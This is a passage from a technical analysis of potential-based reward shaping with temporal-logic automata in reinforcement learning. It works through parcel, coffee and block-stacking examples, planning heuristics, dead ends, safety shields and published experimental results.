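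| Pick the parcel up | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Total after three steps | | −0.271 | −0.271 |
| Deliver | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.729 | – |

Putting the parcel down earns 0.09 less shaping reward than holding on, but by the third step the robot that fetched the key has made up the difference. Over the whole episode, its shaping rewards add up to −1, which is −Φ at the start. Adding the task's own reward of 0.729 gives the solution a return of −0.271, while holding on forever returns −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. The solution is better by 0.729, the same margin as without shaping.

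A robot that is still learning doesn't have these totals. Suppose its table starts at zero, its learning rate is 0.5, and it tries each action once at the start. The entry for putting the parcel down falls to −0.095, while the entries for moving with the parcel fall only to −0.05, so the robot keeps the parcel. If a random action makes it put the parcel down, the entry for an ordinary step falls to −0.045, while the entry for picking the parcel up again stays at 0. The robot then tends to pick up the parcel before it has reached the key (own arithmetic).

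Wiewiora's equivalence with starting values accounts for both preferences. The shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one whose entries start at 1 in the holding states and 0.9 in the empty-handed ones. The true values have the opposite order:

| Situation | d(u) | v*(u) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the parcel, no key | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| Parcel down, no key | 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Parcel down, key on belt | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
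| Holding the parcel, key on belt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The holding states start with higher entries, so the learner explores them until those entries have dropped. If the potential were the true value, putting the parcel down would earn 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and holding on to it would earn −0.073.

The length of the delay depends on the potential. Suppose the learning rate is 1, every entry in the holding states is updated once per round, and the empty-handed entries stay at their starting values. With v*, it takes three rounds for the entry for moving about with the parcel to become lower than the entry for putting it down. It takes two rounds with a constant potential of 1, and eight with the linear potential, which is 2 while holding and 1 otherwise (own arithmetic). The harm from v* is therefore mild here, but it grows with the number of edges the agent must undo.

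Reversing the sign moves the problem to the other half of the task. With −v*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues use, putting the parcel down earns 0.19 and continuing to hold it earns 0.10, so a learner that starts at zero soon puts it down. But waiting then earns more than picking the parcel up, as in the coffee task, even when the key is already on the belt.

Their hierarchical method has a worse problem. Its policy for the edge from "empty-handed" to "holding" is trained only to complete that edge as soon as possible, so the robot picks the parcel straight up again and takes the key only by accident. Counterfactual experiences do not help either. A robot with a parcel in its gripper is never in the empty-handed automaton state, so the extra updates are for product states that cannot occur (own inference).

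Another approach is to give no reward for reversible steps. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) adopts a measure of progression from work on robot planning by Lacerda and colleagues. A step earns the amount by which it reduces the distance to acceptance, but only if the automaton cannot return to the previous state. Every other step earns zero. This prevents the agent from collecting reward by going round a cycle.

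In the parcel task, the robot would earn nothing for picking the parcel up or putting it down, so it would have no reason to keep holding the parcel. It would also get no intermediate reward, because delivery is the only irreversible step (own inference).

The progression reward is not potential-based, and it can change which policy is best. Kwon and colleagues show this with a robot that has to collect an orange and a blue flag within 25 steps. One policy collects the blue flag on step 10 but runs out of time before reaching the orange one, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Another collects the orange flag on step 16 and the blue one on step 20, which completes the task but gives a return of only about 0.34.

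### Local minima and plateaus in planning

Planning researchers met the same difficulty with heuristics, functions that estimate how many actions remain before a goal. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) analysed a heuristic called h⁺ on 30 standard planning domains. h⁺ is the length of the shortest plan in a simplified problem where actions make new facts true but never make old ones false, so a robot that puts a parcel down is still holding it.

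Hoffmann defines a plateau as a largest possible set of states that have the same heuristic value and can all reach one another without leaving the set. An exit is a state with that value from which one action leads to a state with a lower value. A plateau is a bench if the search can reach an exit from it without changing the value, but some of its states are not exits. It is a local minimum if the search cannot reach any exit without changing the value. The exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest exit, counting steps that temporarily raise the value.

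These definitions apply to any function on states, including d(u) on product states (my inference). The cells an agent can occupy without coffee form a bench, because the distance stays at 2 until the agent reaches the coffee. All the unfinished states of the Sussman anomaly form a single bench, and the starting position is two moves from an exit. The states in which the robot holds the parcel but not the key form a local minimum with an exit distance of 3.

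One of Hoffmann's examples closely resembles the parcel task. A robot arm is holding block C, and block B is on block A. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm has to put C down, move B to the table and then pick C up again. At the start h⁺ is 3, because the shortest simplified plan stacks C onto B and then moves B as if nothing were on top of it. After the arm puts C down, h⁺ is 4. In a larger example, the arm has to take apart a stack of n blocks to rebuild it on another block. h⁺ rises as the arm dismantles the stack, and the exit distance grows with n without limit.

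Such cases are common, but 13 of the 30 domains have no local minima under h⁺. In four more, the exit distance from a local minimum has a fixed upper bound, between 2 and 31 steps depending on the domain. In the other 13, it has no bound.

In Grid, one of the domains without local minima, a robot carries keys to locked positions. The parcel task also has no local minimum under h⁺. Along the solution, h⁺ takes the values 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whereas the automaton distance is 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0 (own arithmetic). h⁺ doesn't rise when the robot puts the parcel down because it takes into account that the robot needs the key and an empty gripper. However, computing h⁺ requires the preconditions and effects of every action, which the automaton doesn't contain.

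If a designer has such a model, a planning heuristic can also help a learning agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) used heuristics to generate intermediate rewards and had the agent learn its values as corrections to the heuristics. On several planning domains, their agents needed less experience than agents with a sparse reward. They had to reconcile two scales because heuristics count steps, while reinforcement learning discounts them.

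Exit distance also matters for learning. FF, the planner behind much of Hoffmann's analysis, leaves a plateau by searching all states one step away, then two steps, and so on, so the work can grow exponentially with the exit distance. A learner that relies on random actions faces similar growth. With ε = 0.1 and six actions, the chance of three particular random actions in a row is 1 in 216,000, and each further step divides that chance by 60 (own arithmetic).

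Two differences affect how far the comparison holds. A planner can examine a sequence of actions without carrying it out, while an agent without a model has to take every step. But the planner's heuristic value for a state stays the same however often the search returns to it. A Q-learner with optimistic values lowers its estimates each time it fails to find a reward, so the local minimum gradually attracts it less (own inference).

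### Adding the key to the specification

One can object that the parcel automaton is a poor specification, because the robot needs the key and a formula that omits it is unlikely to produce a useful distance. Hoffmann's results partly support this objection. In a version of the blocks domain without an arm, where each action moves a block directly to its new place, h⁺ has no local minima. When picking up and putting down are separate actions, the exit distance has no upper limit. Hoffmann is cautious about drawing a lesson from this, because plans in the armless version are also half as long.

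Suppose the designer adds the proposition "has key" and counts a delivery only if the robot had both the parcel and the key one step earlier. The distances then depend on which labels the designer allows (own arithmetic):

| Specification | Start | Parcel down | Key taken | Parcel up | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Holding" and "delivered" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| With "has key", one change per step | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
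| Also, no key while the gripper is full | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With "has key", taking the key lowers the distance. Under v*, taking the key earns 0 and waiting without it earns −0.081, whereas both earned −0.09 in the original automaton. The shaping therefore encourages the robot to go to the key once its gripper is empty. But putting the parcel down still raises the distance, because the automaton allows the robot to take the key while holding the parcel. Putting the parcel down earns −0.171 and holding it earns −0.09, so the shaping discourages letting go almost as strongly as before.

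The rise disappears only if the designer also deletes the edge on which the robot picks up the key while its gripper is full. The distance then equals the true number of steps, and v* equals the true value in every state of this example.

To get this far, the designer had to know that the door is locked, that the key opens it and that the gripper holds one thing at a time. The automatic method was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary. A designer who lists such facts for every object has in effect written a planning model, and a planner could use that model to compute a better estimate directly.

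A program can extract more detail from the formula, but it can't recover facts the formula leaves out. Brindise and colleagues mark each part of a formula as true, false or still open at each time step. The resulting record distinguishes an agent that has key A from one that has key B. They propose using it for exploration and reward shaping but have not yet tested it in experiments. In the parcel task, the original formula doesn't mention the key, so no part of the record would change when the robot takes it (own inference).

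The finer automaton can also change the task. If the door is open, the robot could deliver the parcel in one step, for a return of 1, but an automaton that requires the key would make it take four steps, for a return of 0.729. The designer can avoid this by basing the reward on the original automaton and using the finer one only to compute the potential. The invariance guarantee still holds because the potential depends only on the product state, which includes whether the robot has the key. A wrong assumption about the door would then slow learning without changing the best policy (own inference).

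## Dead ends in the automaton and in the environment

A robot that puts down its parcel by mistake can pick it up again, but other mistakes make the task impossible to complete. Only some of these mistakes change the automaton's state.

An agent that breaks a decoration in the coffee task enters a trap state, where the distance is infinite and the automaton value is 0. If the agent instead carries its coffee through a door that locks behind it and cuts it off from the office, it can no longer succeed either, but the automaton is still in u₁, with a distance of 1 and a value of 1. This is an environment dead end, a product state from which acceptance is unreachable although the automaton distance is finite.

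A designer can list the trap states before training, because the backward search that computes the distances never reaches them. Finding environment dead ends also requires knowing which moves the environment allows. *RECREG* mentions a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, and a submarine that has failed to surface and will run out of oxygen. An automaton for "never collide" enters its trap state only when the collision happens, which is too late for the agent to avoid it (own inference).

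### Potentials for trap states

If the linear potential uses 10⁶ in place of a trap's infinite distance, the trap in a four-state automaton has a potential of −999,996, and the invariance guarantee no longer holds. In effect, the agent receives a penalty of about a million for failing.

Suppose the only way to the coffee runs past a decoration, and the agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking it on step 2. Otherwise it delivers the coffee on step 5. Leaving out the constant −Φ(u₀), the risk lowers the agent's expected return by 0.0001 × 0.81 × 999,996, or about 81, while success adds about 3. The best policy is then never to fetch the coffee, and the same is true for any risk above about 1 in 270,000 (own example).

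A designer who wants a careful agent can instead add a penalty to the task's own reward. With a penalty of 1 for a broken decoration, the best policy fetches the coffee unless the risk exceeds about 42 per cent. The penalty does not change v*, because value iteration takes the maximum over labels and a label without a decoration is always available (own arithmetic).

Value iteration gives a trap the value 0, the same as the good terminal state, which satisfies the guarantee if both end the episode. If the episode continues after the failure, the two potentials may differ. Suppose the trap has a potential of −5 and the agent enters it from u₀, where v* is 0.9. That step earns 0.9 × (−5) − 0.9 = −5.4. Each later step in the trap earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, and these rewards total 4.5 when discounted to the moment of failure. The sum is −0.9, the same as with a potential of 0 (own arithmetic).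 The agent gets a larger penalty immediately, and the guarantee still holds because the later rewards offset the difference. The drawback is that the agent must spend the rest of the episode in a state where it can achieve nothing.

Planners that run to a fixed time limit already work this way. In one test in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*, Camacho and colleagues had a planner choose a student's courses and rewarded it if the student passed them all in an order that respected the prerequisites. The potential rose with each course passed and dropped to 0 if the student took a course too early. A planner that looks only three steps ahead can detect this drop, although the lost reward may be much further away.

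### The reward for breaking a decoration

With the published potential, Φ = −v*, an agent earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that, if the task's own rewards are never negative, the agent earns a positive reward for stepping into any terminal state, "even if that terminal state is a bad terminal state".

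In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues had offered a defence. The agent gets the reward for a broken decoration only once and can earn nothing afterwards, whereas an agent that avoids the decorations can go on accumulating reward. This is true, but the accumulated shaping reward never exceeds the bonus. The next table gives shaped returns from u₀ (own arithmetic):

| What the agent does | Φ = −v* | Φ = +v* |
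|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration, on any step | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Waits for ever | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Waits until a 20-step limit, potential not reset | 0.791 | −0.791 |
| Delivers the coffee on step 5 | 1.556 | −0.244 |

An agent that waits forever earns the same as one that breaks a decoration immediately. Avoiding the decorations is worthwhile only because the task itself rewards delivering the coffee. The defence therefore holds for the optimal policy as long as the agent can deliver the coffee, but the shaping contributes nothing to that result.

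The third row covers the case where a time limit stops the episode and the program does not set the potential to zero. Waiting then earns less than breaking a decoration, and the optimal policy can change too. Suppose an agent can deliver the coffee only on the last permitted step and succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the episode ends with the coffee still in its hands and the potential at −1. Trying to deliver is then better than breaking a decoration only if q is above 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent (own derivation). In the original task, trying is better whenever q is above zero.

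The starting values in the agent's table affect how much the bonus misleads it during learning. If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, breaking a decoration for the first time raises that action's entry to 0.45, while a wasted step raises its entry to 0.045 and a step onto the coffee leaves its entry at 0. The agent then prefers the decoration and ends its episodes early, which leaves it less time to find the coffee.

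In Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the entries started at 2. The first broken decoration lowers its entry to 1.45, while a wasted step lowers its entry only to 1.945 and the coffee step only to 1.9 (own arithmetic). The agent therefore learns to avoid decorations from the start, so the high starting values may have hidden the problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents, which used negative potentials and untrained networks, did run into lava more often early in training than agents without shaping.

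With +v*, the agent receives −0.9 or −1.0 when it breaks a decoration. If the table's values start at zero, one attempt is enough to make that step's value negative. Delivery also has a shaping reward of −1, but the task's own reward of 1 cancels it.

The bonus may also explain why shaping harmed Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each automaton edge. They left out the policies for edges into bad terminal states, so no policy is trained to break decorations. But the policy for fetching the coffee receives the shaping reward. It gets a bonus of 1 for reaching the coffee and, in their settings, no penalty for reaching a different automaton state.

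Without shaping, reaching the coffee on step n is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ more than breaking a decoration. If the shaped reward enters the printed formula directly, using −v* reduces this advantage to 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Nine tenths of it is lost because training for this edge stops at u₁, where the potential is −1 instead of the zero that the guarantee requires. With +v*, the advantage would be 1.9 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ (own derivation).

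### A coffee machine behind a one-way door

No choice of sign helps with a dead end that the automaton does not record. Suppose that the office building has two coffee machines. One is 3 steps from the start, behind a door that opens only inwards and cuts the agent off from the office. The other is 12 steps from the start, and the office is another 8 steps away by an open route (own example and arithmetic):

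| Situation | d(u) | v*(u) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, no coffee | 2 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Coffee from the near machine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee from the far machine | 1 | 1 | 0.478 |

Under +v*, picking up coffee earns 0 at either machine, and every other step with coffee in hand earns −0.1 until the agent delivers it. An agent behind the door therefore receives the same rewards as one walking towards the office. The invariance guarantee still holds. Going to the near machine returns −0.9 in the long run and going to the far one returns −0.765, so the best policy is unchanged.

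The agent takes time to find this out. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a shaped table that starts at zero behaves like an unshaped one whose entries start at 1 wherever the agent holds coffee. Behind the door the true value is 0, but each entry is updated from a neighbour that is also too high, so the values shrink by only a tenth at a time. With a learning rate of 1 and one update of every entry per round, heading for the far machine first has the higher value in round 20.

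Suppose the room behind the door has 25 cells, with four moves in each. The 100 entries for moving about with coffee have to fall from 1 to below 0.185 before the trip to the near machine looks worse than the trip to the far one. This takes 17 updates per entry, or about 1,700 steps if the agent spreads them evenly. With a learning rate of 0.5, it takes 33 updates per entry, or about 3,300 steps (own arithmetic).

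Most of this delay comes from optimism rather than from the automaton. A constant potential of 1 in every unfinished state would also need 20 rounds. The linear potential, which is 3 with coffee in hand, needs 30. An unshaped learner that starts at zero already has correct entries behind the door, so it has nothing to unlearn, but it also has no encouragement to explore elsewhere.

The dead end makes errors in handling time limits more serious, because an agent behind the door stays there until time runs out. Suppose the program uses the linear potential with a limit of 25 steps and does not reset the potential at the limit. An agent that still holds coffee at the end keeps 0.9²⁵ × 3, or about 0.215, while an agent that delivers on step 20 gets 0.135, so the best policy is never to deliver (own arithmetic).

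Hierarchical methods fail outright in this building. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a hierarchical policy for fetching coffee goes to the closest coffee station, even when another would make the whole trip shorter. In their office, the agent only takes some extra steps. With the one-way door, it would go to the near machine in every episode and never deliver anything. The higher-level policy could not correct this, because it chooses between automaton edges and both machines correspond to the same edge (own inference).

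Counterfactual experiences, the extra updates for automaton states the agent is not in, shorten the delay a little. Each step the agent takes behind the door before reaching the machine also updates the entry for taking that step with coffee in hand. The potential is the same for both machines unless it also depends on the agent's location.

### Edges that succeed only sometimes

An action can also lead to a dead end by chance. The automaton value does not account for this risk, because it is computed as if every chosen label occurs. For example, an agent with coffee stands at a fork. One step along a ledge takes the agent to the office with probability 0.3; otherwise the agent falls and cannot continue. A safe route takes eight steps. The ledge has a true value of 0.3 and the safe route 0.478, so the agent should take the safe route.

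The agent's observations depend on where it lands. If it falls onto a decoration, the automaton enters the trap state. Under +v*, success earns 0 and failure earns −1, so from the first attempts the step along the ledge is worth −0.7 on average, which is already the correct shaped value.

If the agent falls into a pit with the coffee still in its hand, the automaton stays in u₁, and the failure earns only −0.1, like any other wasted step. The ledge at first looks like the better choice because it earns −0.07 on average, while the first step on the safe route earns −0.1. With a learning rate of 1 and averaged outcomes, the entry for the ledge takes 13 rounds to fall below the entry for the safe route (own example and arithmetic). This fall is as bad for the task as the other one, but the agent learns about it only as the entries for the pit decrease, whereas it learns about the other almost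 at once.

Failure does much less harm if the agent can try again. If a fall only uses up one step and leaves the agent at the fork, the ledge is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.81. This is the value of a three-step route, so the edge behaves like a longer edge rather than a dead end.

### Automata that accept violations

Research on safe reinforcement learning often reverses the meaning of acceptance. *RECREG* deals with rules such as "after picking up a diver, return to the surface within 30 steps". Its automaton accepts a sequence of labels as soon as the sequence breaks the rule. The accepting state therefore represents failure, and the distance to it is the fewest steps in which the agent could break the rule.

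For the diver rule, the automaton is effectively a countdown. The distance to acceptance falls by one on every step after the pick-up until the submarine surfaces. This distance does not depend on depth, so a submarine that needs 12 steps to surface but has 10 left is in an environment dead end, while its automaton distance is about 10 (own inference).

*RECREG* trains a second policy, the backup policy, only to avoid violations, and uses it instead of distance to detect such states. Before the agent acts, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability exceeds a threshold, a "shield" replaces the action with one from the backup policy. The table entry for the rejected action moves towards 0, so the agent can learn that an action is bad without taking it.

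This works for both kinds of dead end, because the estimate comes from what can happen in the environment. But it requires much more information than an automaton potential, since the program has to know the transition probabilities, estimate them from experience or learn the risk directly. If the program estimates them, the number of visits that the safety proof requires for each state and action grows with the square of the number of steps the program looks ahead.

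As a rule of thumb, *RECREG* suggests looking ahead by the largest automaton distance from the start to a violation. This can be too short. In the paper's Safety Gym tasks, where a simulated vehicle has to avoid hazards, the automaton has two states and the distance is 1, but the program looked 30 steps ahead. A vehicle moving towards a hazard may already be unable to stop when it is still many steps away (own inference).

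When the transition probabilities were known, the method met its safety targets in four small environments, within sampling error. In a miniature Pac-Man game, for example, the target was a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a violation, and the agent achieved 99.7 per cent with an average return of 0.995. In the Atari game Seaquest, a neural-network version reduced the violation rate for the diver rule from 17.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Its average return was 2,700, compared with 2,440 for the same learning system without the rule. These figures measure the effect of the shield, not the value of shaping.

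Moving the values of rejected actions towards 0 is safe only if no reward is negative, which *RECREG* assumes in its proof. But the average return in Media Streaming, one of the four small environments, was about −21, so some of its rewards must be negative. Unless the program shifts the rewards, a target of 0 gives a rejected action a higher value than a permitted one, and the agent keeps proposing actions that the shield has to replace (own inference).

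A distance potential on a safety automaton needs the opposite orientation from one on a task automaton. If the agent minimises a cost, steps towards a violation should add to that cost, so the potential has to be higher near acceptance. *RECREG* orders its potentials this way, but the backup policy minimises a cost that is not discounted before the violation, because a late violation is as bad as an early one. The potential at the end of a long safe run therefore does not shrink to zero, and the shaping no longer cancels.

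Suppose a violation costs 10 in total and the potential at distance d is 0.5^(d−1). One policy stays at distance 1 forever and never breaks the rule. Another stays at distance 3 but has a 5 per cent chance of a violation. Apart from the constant for the starting state, the safe policy has a shaped cost of 1, and the risky one has 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.74. The shaping therefore favours the policy that sometimes breaks the rule (own example). If the potential in *RECREG* enters the undiscounted cost, this may be one reason the shaping slightly destabilised learning.

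### Credit for part of a task

Potential-based shaping does not encourage an agent to do as much as possible of a task it cannot complete, though a designer may want that. If no policy can deliver the coffee, every policy has an original return of 0 and a shaped return of −Φ(u₀), so an agent that fetches the coffee and waits at the locked door gets the same return as one that never moves.

The distance at the end of an episode can serve as a measure of partial success. Lacerda and colleagues' progression measure, which Kwon and colleagues turned into a reward, is also based on distance. A program that does not reset the potential at the time limit rewards the agent in much the same way. With +v* and a limit of 20 steps, an agent that ends with coffee keeps 0.9²⁰ × 1, or 0.122. One without coffee keeps 0.109, and one that broke a decoration keeps nothing. An agent that delivers on the last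 step gets 0.135 (own arithmetic).

This order is sensible, but the credit also makes the agent too cautious. Suppose an agent with coffee can try to reach the office on the last step, but breaks a decoration if it fails. With the credit, keeping the coffee is better unless the attempt has at least a 90 per cent chance of success, whereas in the original task the agent should always try.

Any reward for partial success sets such an exchange rate. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for visiting all three rooms, plus a credit of w/3 for each room visited. A safe policy visits two rooms, while a risky one visits all three with probability q and otherwise visits none. Without discounting, the risky policy is better if q(1 + w) is greater than 2w/3. This requires q to exceed about 33 per cent when w = 1, but only about 3 per cent when w = 0.05 (own example). A small credit therefore mostly affects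 the choice between policies with nearly the same chance of full success.

Distance also stops being useful once the automaton enters a trap. In a wildfire test by Camacho and colleagues, the planner has to protect the nine cells of a 3-by-3 grid from long fires. If a single formula covered all nine, one lost cell would make the distance infinite, and saving the other eight would earn nothing (own inference). They instead wrote one formula per cell, each worth 100 at the end of ten steps. A lost cell then puts only its own automaton in a trap, and the planner can still earn up to 800 from the other eight.

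Over 30 trials, taking no action earned an average reward of 263. A basic tree-search planner that looked three steps ahead earned 423 without shaping and 527 with a potential of 100 for every cell not yet lost. Four configurations of PROST, a stronger planner, earned between 617 and 637 with shaping, or six to seven cells on average. Without shaping, they ran out of memory at 512 megabytes, and limiting their memory use gave worse policies. The separate formulas made partial success part of the task's own reward, so the potential could guide the planner towards it without changing which policies were best.

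## What experiments with fixed automaton potentials found

The wildfire planner knew the transition probabilities and could search ahead. Results have been less consistent for agents that learn by trial and error. In small grid worlds, shaping helped agents that stored their values in a table, except those that used a hierarchical method. With neural networks, the published results range from a large gain to a loss.

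### Planning with a known model

*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho et al., 2018) reports two planning experiments. In the wildfire experiment, the potential only separated lost cells from the rest, so the basic planner's gain from 423 to 527 is not evidence that shaping by distance to acceptance helps.

The course-taking problem is a better test. Second-year courses require all first-year courses, and so on, and the only reward comes when the student has passed everything in a permitted order. The potential rises by the same amount with each course passed, as a distance potential would, until a broken prerequisite resets it to 0. Each planner had 30 runs at each problem. The table gives the number of runs that earned the reward for PROST and for UCT, the basic planner from the wildfire test, with a range where PROST's four configurations differed:

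| Problem | PROST, no shaping | UCT, no shaping | PROST, shaping | UCT, shaping | Random orders that are permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of 3 courses | 2–30 | 0 | 30 | 29 | 1 in 1,680 |
| 4 years of 2 courses | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 in 2,520 |
| 4 years of 3 courses | 0–2 | 0 | 30 | 29 | 1 in 369,600 |
| 4 years of 4 courses | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 in 63 million |

The last column suggests why every planner without shaping failed on the larger problems. It gives the probability that a student who takes each course once, in random order, and passes them all will have followed a permitted order (own calculation). In the two larger problems, a planner that searches without guidance will probably never find the reward. With shaping, passing a single course changes the potential, so even a planner that looks three steps ahead can compare its options.

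The problem suits a distance potential because a passed course stays passed, one action can be enough to pass it, and the automaton registers a broken prerequisite at once. Camacho and colleagues did not test the credit for progress separately from the drop after a mistake, so either could account for much of the improvement.

### Tables in two grid worlds

The main learning experiments compare plain Q-learning on product states with two other methods. The first, learning with counterfactual experience, also updates the Q-table entries for every other automaton state after each step. The second, a hierarchical method, trains one low-level policy for each automaton edge and a high-level policy that chooses which edge to attempt next.

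In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho and colleagues tested shaping only in combination with counterfactual experience, using an earlier version of that method called QRM. They compared QRM with shaping to QRM and plain Q-learning without it. The agents alternated between several tasks, each with a single reward of 1 on completion. The researchers did 30 runs per environment, pausing training every 100 steps to measure the current policy on every task. Shaping significantly improved QRM in both grid worlds, the office and a Minecraft-like map where the agent gathers materials and builds objects.

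In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues extended the comparison by testing all three methods with and without shaping. They ran 60 trials in the office world, where the four tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and visit locations A to D, always without breaking a decoration. The Minecraft-like world had ten building tasks, and they ran six trials on each of ten random maps. They also trained agents on a single task in each world.

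| Environment | Runs | Values stored in | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 2019 | 30 | Tables | QRM improved |
| Minecraft-like, 2019 | 30 | Tables | QRM improved |
| Water world, 2019 | 30 | Networks | No benefit to QRM |
| Office, 2022 | 60 | Tables | Q-learning and counterfactual learning improved, hierarchical method got worse |
| Minecraft-like, 2022 | 10 maps, 6 trials each | Tables | Q-learning and counterfactual learning improved, hierarchical method did not |
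| Water world, several tasks, 2022 | 10 maps, 2 trials each | Networks | All three methods got worse |

The learning curves in the two papers use different measures for these results. The 2019 paper plots discounted reward as a share of the best possible, while the 2022 paper plots average reward per step. If the best policy needs 100 steps and an agent needs 104, then with a discount of 0.9 the agent scores 0.66 on the first measure and 0.96 on the second. Shortening the route by a given amount therefore looks like a much larger improvement in the 2019 curves.

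Reusing experience made more difference than shaping. In the office, agents with counterfactual experience soon solved all four tasks optimally, with or without shaping, and far outperformed plain Q-learning. In the Minecraft-like world, Toro Icarte and colleagues call plain Q-learning "hopeless". But shaping adds much less running time. On the single office task, it raised the running time of Q-learning from 2.5 to 3.3 seconds, while counterfactual experience raised it to 11.9 seconds.

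The grid-world gains show that −v* can help, but not that the automaton's ranking of states is the cause. The 2022 experiments started the table entries at 2, which was too high, and −v* reduced the excess. The same explanation applies to counterfactual learning, because shaping is equivalent to changing the starting values for any sequence of updates, including updates for automaton states the agent is not in (own derivation).

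Agents can also use automata that a program learned from experience. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* tests this on three office tasks: coffee, coffee with mail, and the visit to A, B, C and D. Its abstract reports that shaping with the learned automata speeds up convergence, and that agents performed about as well with learned automata as with automata given in advance. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata* confirms the second finding in a larger study.

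The learned automaton for the coffee task has the direct edge from the start to acceptance, so the linear potential does not change when the agent fetches the coffee, and any speed-up from shaping would need another cause (own inference).

### Neural networks in the water world and on a running robot

The water world is a box in which coloured balls move in straight lines and bounce off the walls. The agent is a white ball that can change its speed in four directions, and its tasks are to touch balls of certain colours, often in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a table cannot hold the values, and both papers used variants of deep Q-networks instead.

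Shaping did not help in the 2019 experiments, a result Camacho and colleagues called counter-intuitive. In the 2022 experiments, it made every method perform worse when the agents trained on all ten tasks. One difference between the experiments is that QRM used a separate network for each automaton state in 2019, while counterfactual learning used a single network for all states in 2022.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also used the cheetah-like robot. It earns 1,000 for reaching F by way of B, C, D and E in one task, and 1,000 for every lap between A and B in the other. On the lap task, the learning algorithm found nothing better than a random policy in 30 million steps when it made no use of the reward machine's structure. They write in summary that shaping "helps in discrete domains but it does not in continuous domains", even though rewards this sparse would seem ideal for shaping.

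The potential −v* is especially awkward with a reward of 1,000. If the designer computes it for the run to F with a discount of 0.99 and leaves out the small penalty for using the joints, the potential at the start is about −961. Standing still then earns 9.6 per step, while reaching B earns 0 on the step of arrival (own arithmetic). The optimal policy still runs to F, but an agent with an untrained network has an immediate incentive to stay put.

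### A gain on block stacking, and newer comparisons

Shaping did help a neural network in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021). Camacho and colleagues trained a simulated arm to choose pick and place actions from a camera image. The potential γ^d rises towards the goal, and half the training data came from stored demonstrations. They compared four versions of a deep Q-network: one with only a reward at the goal, one with shaping, one that received the automaton state as an extra input, and one with both shaping and the extra input.

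On the simplest task, stacking one red block on another, shaping alone was not enough for a good policy, but the combination performed much better. The largest values that the networks assigned to each kind of action show why. With both blocks on the table, the arm should pick:

| Situation and network | Pick | Place | Margin for the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on table: optimal values | 0 | −0.147 | 0.147 |
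| Both on table: shaping only | −0.073 | −0.090 | 0.017 |
| Both on table: shaping and automaton state | −0.021 | −0.152 | 0.131 |
| One in gripper: optimal values | −0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| One in gripper: shaping only | −0.150 | −0.112 | 0.038 |
| One in gripper: shaping and automaton state | −0.355 | −0.061 | 0.294 |

The shaping-only network ranked the actions correctly in this episode, but by such a small margin that the arm sometimes chose the wrong one. The correct action depends on whether the image shows one block or two, so the network has to distinguish these cases. Camacho and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the demonstrations. Every correct action has the value 0 under this potential, so the network first learns to predict 0 for both picking and placing wherever red appears in the image.

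They then changed how the blocks looked. Shaping alone did somewhat better at stacking a green block on a red one, and the network learned to stack a small block on a big one. When the simulator changed the blocks' colour according to whether the gripper held a block, shaping alone did as well as the combination. The network's ability to recognise the stage of the task had therefore limited performance in the first task.

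On a longer task, placing three coloured blocks in their bins, the combination needed 2,000 training batches to reach a good policy. Shaping alone needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate, and the automaton state without shaping never produced a good policy, so the shaping reward clearly mattered here. But each edge takes one action to complete, so the potential reflects the true number of steps, and with the demonstrations the agent doesn't have to find the goal by chance.

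A comparison in *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) removes both advantages. Cloete and colleagues trained neural-network policies on many temporal-logic tasks at once, including navigating with drones and handling cubes with a robot arm. Adding a potential on automaton states, in the style of Toro Icarte and colleagues, brought slight gains late in training in one environment and none in the cube environment. Cloete and colleagues likewise point out that such a potential gives no direction towards the current subgoal, so it doesn't help an arm that has never grasped a cube learn to grasp one.

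Two other recent papers add little on this question. In *RECREG*, whose automaton records safety violations, automaton shaping left one method with a suboptimal policy and reduced another to a policy that earned no reward. Alinejad and colleagues use a shortest-path potential in a baseline they call LPOPL. The original LPOPL (Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018) worked directly on the formula and used no automaton, so the baseline's result does not apply to it. The potential printed by Alinejad and colleagues also has the wrong orientation.

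### Why shaping failed with the hierarchical method

The bonus that −v* gives for breaking a decoration may have harmed the hierarchical method in the office. But it cannot explain the result in the Minecraft-like world, because the task descriptions there include no way to fail.

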